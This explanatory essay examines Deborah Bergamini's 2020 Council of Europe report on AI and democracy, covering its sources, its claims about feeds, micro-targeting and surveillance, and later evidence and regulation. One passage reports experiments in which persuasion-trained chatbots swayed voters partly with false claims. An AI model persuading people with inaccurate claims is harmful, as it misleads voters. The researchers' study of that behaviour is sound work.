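# Deborah Bergamini's 2020 Council of Europe report on artificial intelligence and democracy

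## What is the report, and how did it come about?

*Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020) is a report by the Italian parliamentarian Deborah Bergamini on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects democracy. She presented it to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in September 2020 (Doc. 15150). Bergamini argues that states and large companies can use AI to manipulate voters, watch citizens and accumulate power. She argues that companies' own ethics codes cannot stop this, and that European governments should therefore agree on a binding treaty. The Assembly endorsed that demand in October 2020. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

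### The Council of Europe and its texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including all 27 EU countries, and every one of them had signed up to the European Convention on Human Rights, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy notes in *COE Parliamentarians Call for Democratic Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, the Council of Europe works mostly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. States outside the organisation can ratify its conventions too, so the Assembly had some reason to speak of a "global regulatory framework" for AI.

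The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of the national parliaments, can urge governments to act but cannot make law. Neither Bergamini's report nor anything the Assembly adopted based on it could oblige a government or a company to do anything, but the Assembly could press the Committee of Ministers to start work on a treaty.

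Doc. 15150 contains texts of different standing, which are easy to confuse when quoting. It opens with a draft resolution and a draft recommendation, both of which became official texts after the Assembly voted for them. A resolution sets out the Assembly's own position, in this case addressed to the governments of the member states, while a recommendation is a request to the Committee of Ministers. Véronique Leblanc explains the difference in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, a news item for the press agency Agence Europe.

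The explanatory memorandum follows the drafts and takes up most of the document. Bergamini wrote it as rapporteur, the Assembly member who prepares a report on a committee's behalf, and explains her reasons for the drafts in the first person. The Assembly did not necessarily adopt the claims she makes there. For example, she spends three paragraphs on the danger that citizens might come to prefer machines to politicians as policymakers, but the resolution has no corresponding passage.

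### From motion to resolution

The report began with a motion from the Assembly's Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy in April 2019. In the one-page motion, PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019), the committee said that AI was already influencing democracy through interference in elections, personalised political targeting and the quick spread of misinformation. It expressed concern about the power of a few large companies and warned that state surveillance and automated censorship might produce "digital authoritarianism – a new social order competing with democracy". Bergamini later used this phrase in her memorandum, and the Assembly adopted it in its resolution. The committee called for urgent national and international regulation.

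So the report's account of the problem and its proposed solution were in place, in outline, before the committee had appointed a rapporteur or heard a witness on the subject. The motion also shows a practical motive. Officials at the Council of Europe were already considering a new legal instrument on AI, and the committee wanted the Assembly to help draft it from an early stage.

The Assembly referred the motion back to the committee for a report on 12 April 2019. Bergamini, a member of the Assembly's centre-right group, the EPP/CD, became rapporteur on 25 June. On 11 September, before her first hearing, the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. From then on, Bergamini was writing her report in support of that work.

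The committee held its hearing on 2 October 2019 with three speakers: Birgit Schippers, a senior lecturer in politics at St Mary's University College in Belfast; Paul Nemitz, principal adviser in the European Commission's department for justice and consumers; and Yannick Meneceur, from the Council of Europe's own staff. Nine days later Bergamini spoke in Paris to the Global Parliamentary Network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works on economic policy. She told the meeting that AI's darker side was beginning to emerge, because people could use it to "manipulate or distort reality". According to PACE's *‘Darker side’ of AI beginning to emerge, warns rapporteur*, her examples were new electoral processes and the online micro-targeting of voters, which means using data about small groups or individuals to choose which political messages to send them. She conceded that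 politicians sometimes struggle to understand the technology well enough to act on it. She also insisted on human intervention, saying that neither democracy nor justice could exist without it.

On 27 January 2020 the committee exchanged views with Dario Fumagalli, a legal expert on privacy. In early April, as governments turned to AI and surveillance technology to track the coronavirus, Bergamini issued a public warning. She said that AI was a "powerful tool" against outbreaks but not a "silver bullet", and that excessive or unethical use could gravely violate the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Agence Europe's *COVID-19, PACE rapporteur calls for reduction of artificial intelligence surveillance* (2020) quotes her as saying that governments should limit the tools "both in terms of purpose and time". She also called on them to scale back any new monitoring powers once the pandemic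 was over.

The resolution includes neither demand. Its only mention of Covid-19 is about how AI helps pharmaceutical research and the analysis of medical data. In the memorandum, Bergamini observes that surveillance technology had become prominent during the pandemic, but she treats this as one example among others.

She held her last consultations by videoconference in May and June 2020. She spoke to Steven Feldstein, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and to three members of Facebook's European office in Brussels who worked on EU affairs or public policy: Marisa Jiménez Martín, Janne Elvelid and Michela Palladino. Facebook is the only company on her list, and none of the eight people she consulted has a computer scientist's job title. There is little expertise on the list about what recommendation algorithms do to their users, which is the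 subject of much of the memorandum, although a parliamentary inquiry into regulation can reasonably lean towards lawyers and policy people.

The committee approved the report in September, and the Assembly took it up on 22 October 2020. Because of the pandemic, an online meeting of the Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, replaced the autumn session, as PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020) explains. Every member of the Assembly could speak, but only the Standing Committee's members, some 60 people, could vote. They adopted two texts with the same title as the report: Resolution 2341, which is PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), and Recommendation 2181. The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The adopted texts differ from the drafts only in wording. For example, "elaboration" of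 a treaty became "preparation", and the risk that AI might "damage" democracy became a risk that it might "weaken" it.

Bergamini's report was one of seven on AI that day. PACE lists all seven by title and document number, and Cabrera Blázquez (2020), in *Parliamentary Assembly*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, names the same topics. Leblanc counted five, leaving out the reports on discrimination and on brain-computer interfaces. Besides Bergamini's, the other four covered policing and criminal justice, healthcare, labour markets and self-driving vehicles. The committee had asked for something like this in its motion, with proposals from every committee concerned, and Bergamini's was the general report of the set.

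### Where the material comes from

The memorandum synthesizes other people's work and contains no survey, experiment or data of Bergamini's own. She writes that AI's effect on the balance of power between institutions "needs more structured research". At the start of her chapter on threats to democracy, she says that it draws largely on two studies, with contributions from experts and committee members.

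The older study is Körner (2019), in *Digitalpolitik*, the German edition of a paper on AI, big data and the future of democracy that Kevin Körner wrote for Deutsche Bank Research. The other is Muller (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, published in June 2020, three months before Bergamini's report. Catelijne Muller is president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that CAHAI had engaged for expert advice, according to ALLAI's *The Impact of AI on Human Rights*. Bergamini's use of the paper is somewhat circular, since she drew on advice written for CAHAI to argue that CAHAI's work deserved full support. Both studies also draw on people Bergamini consulted. Körner relies on Feldstein for the spread of Chinese surveillance technology, and Muller cites Nemitz.

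In several places, Bergamini copied whole sentences from Muller without quotation marks. The memorandum repeats word for word Muller's sentence that "if too much political power is concentrated in a few private hands" that put shareholder value above the common good, this could threaten the authority of democratic states. Bergamini also copied most of a sentence in which Muller argued that facial recognition in public places may interfere with free expression because it removes the anonymity of being in a group. She left out Muller's condition, "if everyone in the group could potentially be recognized", so the memorandum states without qualification that group anonymity "no longer exists".

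Bergamini adapted a passage from Körner, a bank analyst, who wrote that the rapid integration of social media platforms into every part of users' lives had created new openings for targeted, personalised, automated and often unnoticed influence. Her report says instead that the integration of AI into communication tools and social media opens the way to "targeted, personalised and often unnoticed influence". The Assembly then adopted her wording in the resolution.

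Borrowing of this kind is common in parliamentary reports, which are meant to give politicians grounds for a decision, and Bergamini named both authors. But her memorandum leaves out some of their caveats, such as Muller's point that nobody knows exactly how influential micro-targeted advertising is. Readers have to go back to the studies to judge how strong the evidence is.

### What Bergamini means by AI

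There was no agreed definition of AI in 2020, and Bergamini quotes four, from the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO. For a working description, she refers to an appendix intended for all the Assembly's reports on AI. It defines AI as computer-based systems that take in data from their environment and process it with statistical algorithms to reach preset goals. The rules in those algorithms may come from people. In machine learning, the computer derives the rules by analysing very large data sets and keeps refining them as new data arrives. Deep learning is an advanced form of machine learning that uses many layers of artificial neural networks. People may be unable to follow how such a system reaches its results, which is why it is called a "black box". The term can also refer to a system whose workings a company keeps secret as its intellectual property.

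The appendix, which also contains five ethical principles for AI, sorts systems by the breadth of what they can do:

- Narrow AI performs a single, defined task, such as recognising faces or supporting a medical diagnosis. All AI in existence in 2020 falls under this heading in the appendix, however sophisticated it was.
- Artificial general intelligence would be able to perform all the functions of the human brain. It "still lies in the future".
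- Artificial super-intelligence would exceed the capabilities of the human brain.

The memorandum does not build on the last two categories. Bergamini mentions in one sentence that some people fear AI will go from benefiting humanity to "taking it over", then turns to the problem of definitions. Her subject is what people do with AI, especially people in governments and large companies.

Bergamini again adapted her list of the main dangers from Körner, whose English text is quoted in Democracy Digest's *Digital politics*. Körner's list covered the ways "digital technology" could undermine democracy, and he based it on "the experience of the last few years and mounting anecdotal evidence". Bergamini kept the sentence but changed "digital technology" to "the use of AI-based technology" and cut the reference to anecdotal evidence, which makes the list look better supported and more specific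 to AI than it was. Only one of Körner's seven headings mentions AI, the one on how AI and automation affect competitiveness and support for democracy. Bergamini left it out, perhaps because a separate report covered labour markets. She also left out the loss of privacy, addiction to social media and mass surveillance, though mass surveillance has its own section later in the memorandum, under Körner's heading.

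The five areas in which, on her account, AI can threaten democracy are:

1. access to information, where she includes misinformation, "echo chambers" (settings in which people meet mostly views they already hold) and the erosion of critical thinking;
2. targeted manipulation of citizens;
3. interference in electoral processes;
4. erosion of civil rights;
5. shifts of financial and political power in the data economy.

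## How does the report say AI distorts elections and public debate, and is it right?

Bergamini makes two arguments in paragraphs 17 to 24 of her memorandum, one about what social media platforms show their users and one about what political campaigns do with voters' data.

Bergamini's first argument starts from the premise that a democracy needs informed citizens who meet people with other views and look for common solutions. She argues that Facebook and its competitors work against this because their revenue depends on users staying on the site and reacting to what they see. The algorithms that decide which posts and advertisements each user sees therefore promote whatever engages people. Users get more of what they already like and less of what they disagree with, falsehoods spread if they attract attention, and debate breaks up into echo chambers. Bergamini presents the spread of falsehoods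 as an inference, writing that "it can be assumed" that an algorithm will make misinformation more visible as long as engagement goes up.

Her second argument is that AI lets campaigns track public mood in real time and adjust their message to suit it. Campaigns can also use psychological and behavioural profiles to win a voter over, turn the voter against an opponent, or reinforce an existing choice. Bergamini accepts that micro-targeting may look like ordinary commercial advertising, but she considers it a substantial threat when campaigns rely on "the collection and manipulation of users' data" to influence opinions and election results. This test is loose because nearly all online targeting relies on collected data. It also combines two complaints that need different evidence. Taking people's data without permission wrongs them even if the advertising has no effect, whereas a claim about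 election results needs evidence about votes.

### The 64% figure

Bergamini supports the first argument with Facebook's own research. She writes that the company's team concluded that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to [their] recommendation ...". Her source is *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents and interviews.

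The figure comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a subset of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on them. According to Lee, 64% of joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

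The 64% is a share of joins, so we can't tell from it how many people joined, how many would have found the group anyway, or whether membership changed anyone's views. There is also no baseline. If recommendations produced a similar share of joins to gardening groups, the 64% would reflect how people find Facebook groups in general and have little to do with extremism. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report how Lee defined "extremist" or whether the figure covers groups outside Germany.

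Bergamini leaves out the year and the German setting, so readers could easily take the figure as a description of Facebook in 2020. The figure also concerns Facebook's group suggestions, which are separate from the News Feed, the feature she discusses most. Her examples of content-shaping algorithms, which she quotes from a report by Nathalie Maréchal and Ellery Roberts Biddle for the think tank New America, are Facebook's News Feed, Twitter's timeline and YouTube's recommendation engine.

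None of this clears Facebook of blame. After the article appeared, the company said it had fixed the problem. But a later Journal article, quoted by Election Law Blog, describes an August 2020 internal presentation on hyperpartisan US groups that were still using Facebook's tools. The company then announced it would stop recommending political groups, according to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*.

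Bergamini did not use better evidence for her argument that appeared in the same Journal article. In a 2018 slide, Facebook employees warned that the company's algorithms, if left unchecked, would feed users "more and more divisive content" to gain their attention and time. Later that year, a team working on polarisation described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth" because they might reduce engagement. These documents bear directly on the link between revenue and divisive content, but they record what employees believed, and the article does not reproduce the underlying data.

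### What feeds do to their users

Researchers have since tested most of Bergamini's chain by changing what people see. In the first large experiments, which academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, some users saw the newest posts first. Others saw fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. On their face, these results count against the echo chamber theory, since people who saw less from their own side did not become detectably less polarised.

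Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, complicate that reading. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Because X already let users choose their feed, the assignment switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

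Switching it off changed nothing politically, as in the Meta experiments. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift came to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. (A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically spread around the average.)

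Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that people who turn it off keep following the same accounts. If that is right, the Meta researchers may have found no effect from removing an algorithm because it had already influenced users. Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ in some unmeasured way from those who do not.

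Bergamini was also right that the algorithm favours engaging posts. In the experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed posts by news organisations 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often, which fits her worry about how well informed citizens are.

The experiment gives less support to her claim about echo chambers, which she defines in a footnote as containing no opposing views at all. Users saw far more from their own side than from the other on both feeds, so much of the sorting came from the accounts they had chosen to follow. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, although it also favoured activists from their own side. The larger effect was a tilt towards one side's content across the whole platform, which Bergamini's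 theory of isolated users does not predict.

The algorithm also did not change affective polarisation, which means hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers found such an effect when they intervened more precisely. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw were flagged.

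After three days of unaltered use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that these shifts match about three years of change in American attitudes, but the confidence intervals are wide, and the lower bound for the warming effect is barely above zero. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the feed with fewer flagged posts, but that difference had gone by the final survey.

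Stray and colleagues then tested whether such effects last and whether they appear on other platforms. They assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternative ranking systems across Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Some systems promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another inserted news from reliable outlets. In the pooled results, the five systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. They had no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might achieve more.

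Together, these experiments support a weaker version of Bergamini's claim. The content of a feed can make people slightly more or less hostile to their opponents, and a platform's algorithm can move opinions on current issues. Nobody has shown that algorithms caused the long rise in polarisation, which in the United States began well before social media. All of the participants were American, whereas most of the countries Bergamini was addressing have several parties and different media.

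The evidence for Bergamini's assumption about profit is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hostile and moralising posts attracted more engagement. Yet Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they flagged drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that demoting them had no significant effect on the time people spent on X. In the longer experiment, the alternative rankings reduced daily use per person by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Platforms may therefore lose less from calmer feeds than Bergamini supposed. This weakens her account of their motives but makes the remedy look easier for them to accept.

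Bergamini only assumed that algorithms boost falsehood, and this step in her argument remains the least tested. None of these experiments measured whether users saw more false posts. Stray and colleagues point to growing evidence that misleading content is fairly rare in most people's feeds, which suggests that any harm falls on a minority who consume a lot of it.

### Cambridge Analytica and the tailored message

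For her second argument, Bergamini turns to the 2016 US presidential election. She writes that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica "was accused of helping Donald Trump win the election" by promoting content against Hillary Clinton. She also mentions reports that some news aggregators and mainstream outlets had favoured Clinton. She cites no source for either allegation and does not connect the second to AI.

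The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been investigating the use of personal data in politics since 2017. It sent Parliament its final account on 2 October 2020, after Bergamini had presented her report and twenty days before the Assembly voted. The ICO (2020) confirmed how Cambridge Analytica got its data. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had built a personality quiz app that some 300,000 Facebook users took. The app also collected their friends' data, covering up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company used the data to model personality traits and passed on data about roughly 30 million US voters to Cambridge Analytica, which matched it by name, date of birth and location with voter files and consumer records. Cambridge Analytica then scored people on matters such as partisanship and grouped similar voters as possible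 targets for advertising.

The investigators were much less impressed by the technology. Cambridge Analytica had mostly used free, widely available software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Its staff doubted the processing and worried about its leaders' public claims. The company advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

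The ICO suspected that Kogan's data had played some part in the 2016 presidential campaign but could not establish which data, if any, had been used in which advertisements. It did not try to measure an effect on votes, which was outside its job as a privacy regulator. Bergamini's word "accused" was therefore accurate, and the investigation did not change that. The misuse of data is well documented, but the case is poor evidence that AI profiling can decide an election. Muller's caveat about the unknown influence of micro-targeted advertising would have been useful here. The Meta experiment in which users saw no political advertisements gives some further reason for doubt.

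The chatbots Bergamini described in 2020 collected feedback from voters, but those since built on large language models can argue with them, a means of persuasion the memorandum barely considers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue increased its persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

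Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques.

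So Bergamini was right to expect AI to persuade people but probably wrong about the method. Her memorandum attributes the danger to psychological profiling, while these experiments suggest that more of it comes from conversations packed with claims the listener has no time to check. A rule against harvesting personal data would do little to prevent that. The effect in a real campaign is less certain, because participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to the machine, and undecided voters with little interest in politics may not.

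### Deepfakes and foreign interference

The 2020 memorandum mentions deepfakes, videos in which an algorithm has replaced one person with another, only in a list of trends reported by unnamed "political experts". Bergamini's second report on AI and democracy, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), covers them at much greater length and also describes recent cases of election interference.

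The most serious case is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election of 24 November 2024 because of digital manipulation on large platforms, particularly TikTok. Bergamini writes that someone "reportedly" used these techniques and that a foreign power was "most probably" responsible. She does not mention deepfakes, and coordinated accounts can promote a candidate's ordinary videos without any synthetic content. She also gives no estimate of how many votes the manipulation changed, but suspicion of it was certainly enough to cancel a national vote.

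Russia's campaign before the Moldovan parliamentary election of September 2025 cost the equivalent of more than 1% of Moldova's GDP, according to Bergamini. The governing pro-European party still kept its majority. This shows why the size of an operation is a poor measure of its influence, though the campaign may still have reduced the party's margin.

There is also strong evidence from elsewhere that AI is used to influence elections. In February 2024 French authorities identified "Portal Kombat", a Russian network that floods the internet with false stories, which may end up in chatbots' training data. Candidates themselves circulate flattering synthetic images, known as "softfakes". Voters can also get distorted information from AI even when no one intends to deceive them. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned that chatbots gave unreliable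 and clearly biased voting advice. Bergamini presents no evidence that any of these cases changed an election result.

### Censorship and hate speech

Bergamini criticizes the platforms both for removing too much content and for removing too little, and the two complaints are in tension. In paragraph 18 she accuses them of "automated censorship", which she describes as removing information and views that their owners dislike. In her conclusions she complains that the same companies take no responsibility for hate speech and violent content on their sites.

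The report can consistently object to platforms both censoring speech and spreading hate if its complaint is about who decides. A company that answers to nobody can delete lawful opinions and promote hateful ones, and public rules with independent oversight might restrain it in both respects. Bergamini probably means this, given the demands she goes on to make. But she never says which speech platforms should remove, gives no example of the censorship she describes, and does not discuss the mistakes automated filters make. A stricter filter catches more hate speech but also more legitimate posts, and a regulator would face that trade-off just as a company does.

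Horwitz and Seetharaman, whom Bergamini cites, show why the choice is hard. They report that when Facebook's engineers tried to reduce clickbait, they affected conservative speech more than liberal speech in aggregate, because there were more clickbait accounts and publishers on the far right. Executives resisted such proposals partly for that reason. Demoting a post is milder than deleting it, but people whose posts disappear from view may still call it censorship.

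### "Reportedly" and "a real threat"

Bergamini also expresses more certainty about the danger than the Parliamentary Assembly does. She concludes in her memorandum that the use of AI, and its potential for abuse, "poses a real threat" to the institutions of democracy. This sentence comes from Birgit Schippers, who spoke at the committee's hearing, according to the footnotes in the Assembly's French edition. The Assembly writes in its resolution that AI "reportedly is" used to disrupt democracy through interference in elections, and has "seemingly" amplified misinformation, echo chambers, propaganda and hate speech.

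The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be real before anyone has carried it out, and on the evidence of 2020 the Assembly's wording was better. But the Assembly also made a stronger claim than the draft. The draft listed the erosion of critical thinking and the rise of populism after the spread of misinformation, and the Assembly inserted the word "thus" between misinformation and the other two. It therefore presented them as consequences of misinformation, even though it had hedged on whether AI was spreading misinformation at all.

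## How does the report say AI takes power away from citizens?

In paragraphs 25 to 31 of her memorandum, Bergamini argues that AI transfers power from citizens to states that watch them, companies that answer to shareholders, and machines that nobody elected.

### Surveillance by states

Bergamini expects surveillance to work partly through fear. Facial recognition takes away people's anonymity in a crowd, so some will stay away from demonstrations. Others may keep their opinions to themselves or avoid certain sources of information because they suspect that an algorithm will one day use the record to decide whether they get a job or promotion. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. She also expects governments to combine face, voice and motion recognition with predictive software to anticipate protests and control large crowds. She grants that the same tools can improve security and traffic,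 but broad use could lead to the "digital authoritarianism" that the committee had warned of in its motion. In the memorandum she attributes this danger to states alone, while the Assembly's resolution adds private actors.

The best evidence that such tools suppress protest comes from China. Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses weather conditions that make local unrest more likely on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. Such weather increased unrest less in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Increasing the stock of police contracts by one standard deviation cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution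 cameras cut it by half, but cameras without the software did not suppress unrest. Facial recognition contracts with other government offices made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local government.

However, police did not buy the software at random, so something else about the places that bought it could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

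Their data cannot separate the effect of fear from that of early police intervention. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to do so by matching 136,330 Chinese protests with the cameras visible in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some of it may have moved a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that visible cameras make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. This is a correlation, but if the explanation is right, prediction, which Bergamini covers in half a sentence, matters more than the crowd's loss of anonymity.

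Fear of surveillance also has some effect on what people say. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which some people read a reminder of government surveillance before answering a survey. An earlier version of the paper (Karpa, 2025), with 5,025 participants, found that the reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Declining to answer a survey question is a much smaller act than staying away from a protest, and people give up nothing by doing it.

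In democracies the evidence is more mixed. Hungary's parliament restricted assemblies for LGBT rights in March 2025 and legalised facial recognition to identify organisers and participants, according to Human Rights Watch's *Budapest Pride 2025* (2025). Before the Budapest Pride march that June, the authorities put up extra cameras in the city centre, and anyone who attended risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about $586). The lower estimate of the turnout is around 100,000, from OPB's *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary’s ban* (2025). The organisers claimed more than 200,000, and the previous record was 35,000, according to DW. The threat may have kept some people at home, but the ban seems to have brought out many more. Fining 100,000 people is difficult, so a very large crowd has some protection even when the police can recognise every face, but a small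 group protesting about an unpopular cause does not.

The Hungarian law also shows why Bergamini had wanted limits on what surveillance tools could be used for during the pandemic. The government applied a policing tool to people whose offence was attending a march. Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports a later change of course, but cameras can stay in place after the law that justified them is gone.

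For *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* (2025), Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues observed Extinction Rebellion protests in The Hague and interviewed activists, police officers and others. They confirmed a chilling effect, but found that while some people became extremely cautious, others became extremely open about what they were doing. The police adapted too, and officers who wear balaclavas to protect their own privacy can look more threatening to protesters. The study is useful for understanding how surveillance changes protest, but interviews at demonstrations can't measure how many people stayed away.

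Bergamini also warns that governments' predictive systems can amplify old prejudices and undermine equal treatment. TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* gives an example from London, where police stopped and searched Sean Thompson, a Black campaigner against knife crime, in 2024 after software wrongly matched his face to a watchlist. In eight London trials between 2016 and 2018, 96% of initial alerts were false. The software has improved since then, but greater accuracy also makes it harder to protest anonymously. London's police have since used live facial recognition at two major demonstrations, and Britain still has no specific law on it.

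### Companies that answer to shareholders

In paragraph 27, Bergamini argues that a few companies hold an unprecedented concentration of data and own the algorithms that process it. These companies used to be channels between people and institutions, but now they set the agenda. Because they put shareholder value first, their political power can threaten the authority of democratic states. She adds that partnerships between companies and governments in policing, intelligence and border control make it harder to separate public duties from private interests.

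She gives no figures for this concentration and does not discuss competition law, the usual remedy for it. The X experiment has since supported the claim about setting the agenda, as the platform's algorithm changed which issues some users considered important. The Chinese study supports the claim about partnerships, as it shows that surveillance can increase the power of both states and companies. Beraja and colleagues found that companies with a police contract from a place with recent unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

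The resolution on Bergamini's report contains five demands on social media platforms, which the memorandum does not discuss one by one. Two years later the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which covers much of the same ground:

| The Assembly's demand | The Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
| More transparency about the factors behind algorithmic content | Platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. |
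| More flexibility for users to decide how algorithms shape what they see | The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. |
| More systematic human rights due diligence, so that platforms understand their social impact | The largest platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, public debate and elections every year, and reduce them. |
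| Possibly an independent expert body to oversee platforms and their algorithms | The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, alongside national regulators. Auditors check compliance, but the platforms pay them. |
| Tighter privacy controls on user data | Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling children, or by profiling anyone with sensitive data such as political opinions. |

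The EU went further than the Assembly on due diligence, which the Assembly only wanted to "urge" platforms to do, but it did less on oversight, because the Commission is the EU's executive and not an independent expert body. The Act's privacy rules are narrow because the EU already had a general data protection law. The demand for user choice may achieve little even where platforms comply, since people who switched off X's algorithm did not change their political views. The Act also does nothing directly for citizens of Council of Europe members outside the EU, which made up 20 of the 47 members in 2020.

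The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In 2026 it focused on whether companies' risk assessments were adequate. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives two examples. The shopping site Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own recommender system promoted illegal products. Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary", according to the Commission's preliminary findings. Other preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram concern infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations.

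*EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu was fined €200 million and must now study how its recommendations may spread illegal goods. The largest fine up to July 2026 was €550 million, against AliExpress, another shopping site (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). These cases show that a regulator can examine a recommender system and punish a company for not understanding it, which is close to what the Assembly wanted. But they are about unsafe products and children. The Commission has yet to show in a case of this size that it can do the same for the political harms that concerned Bergamini, which are much harder to measure.

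### When a state overrules an AI company

Bergamini worries that companies are becoming too strong for democratic states. But the US government has since shown that it can still overrule a leading AI developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible model. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

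It is less clear that this was democratic control. An elected president heads the government that acted, and Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. But an executive order from the same month includes a clause saying that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this clause the most important in the order. In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without the text, voters and legislators cannot judge the rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the administration more generally for governing through broad executive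 discretion.

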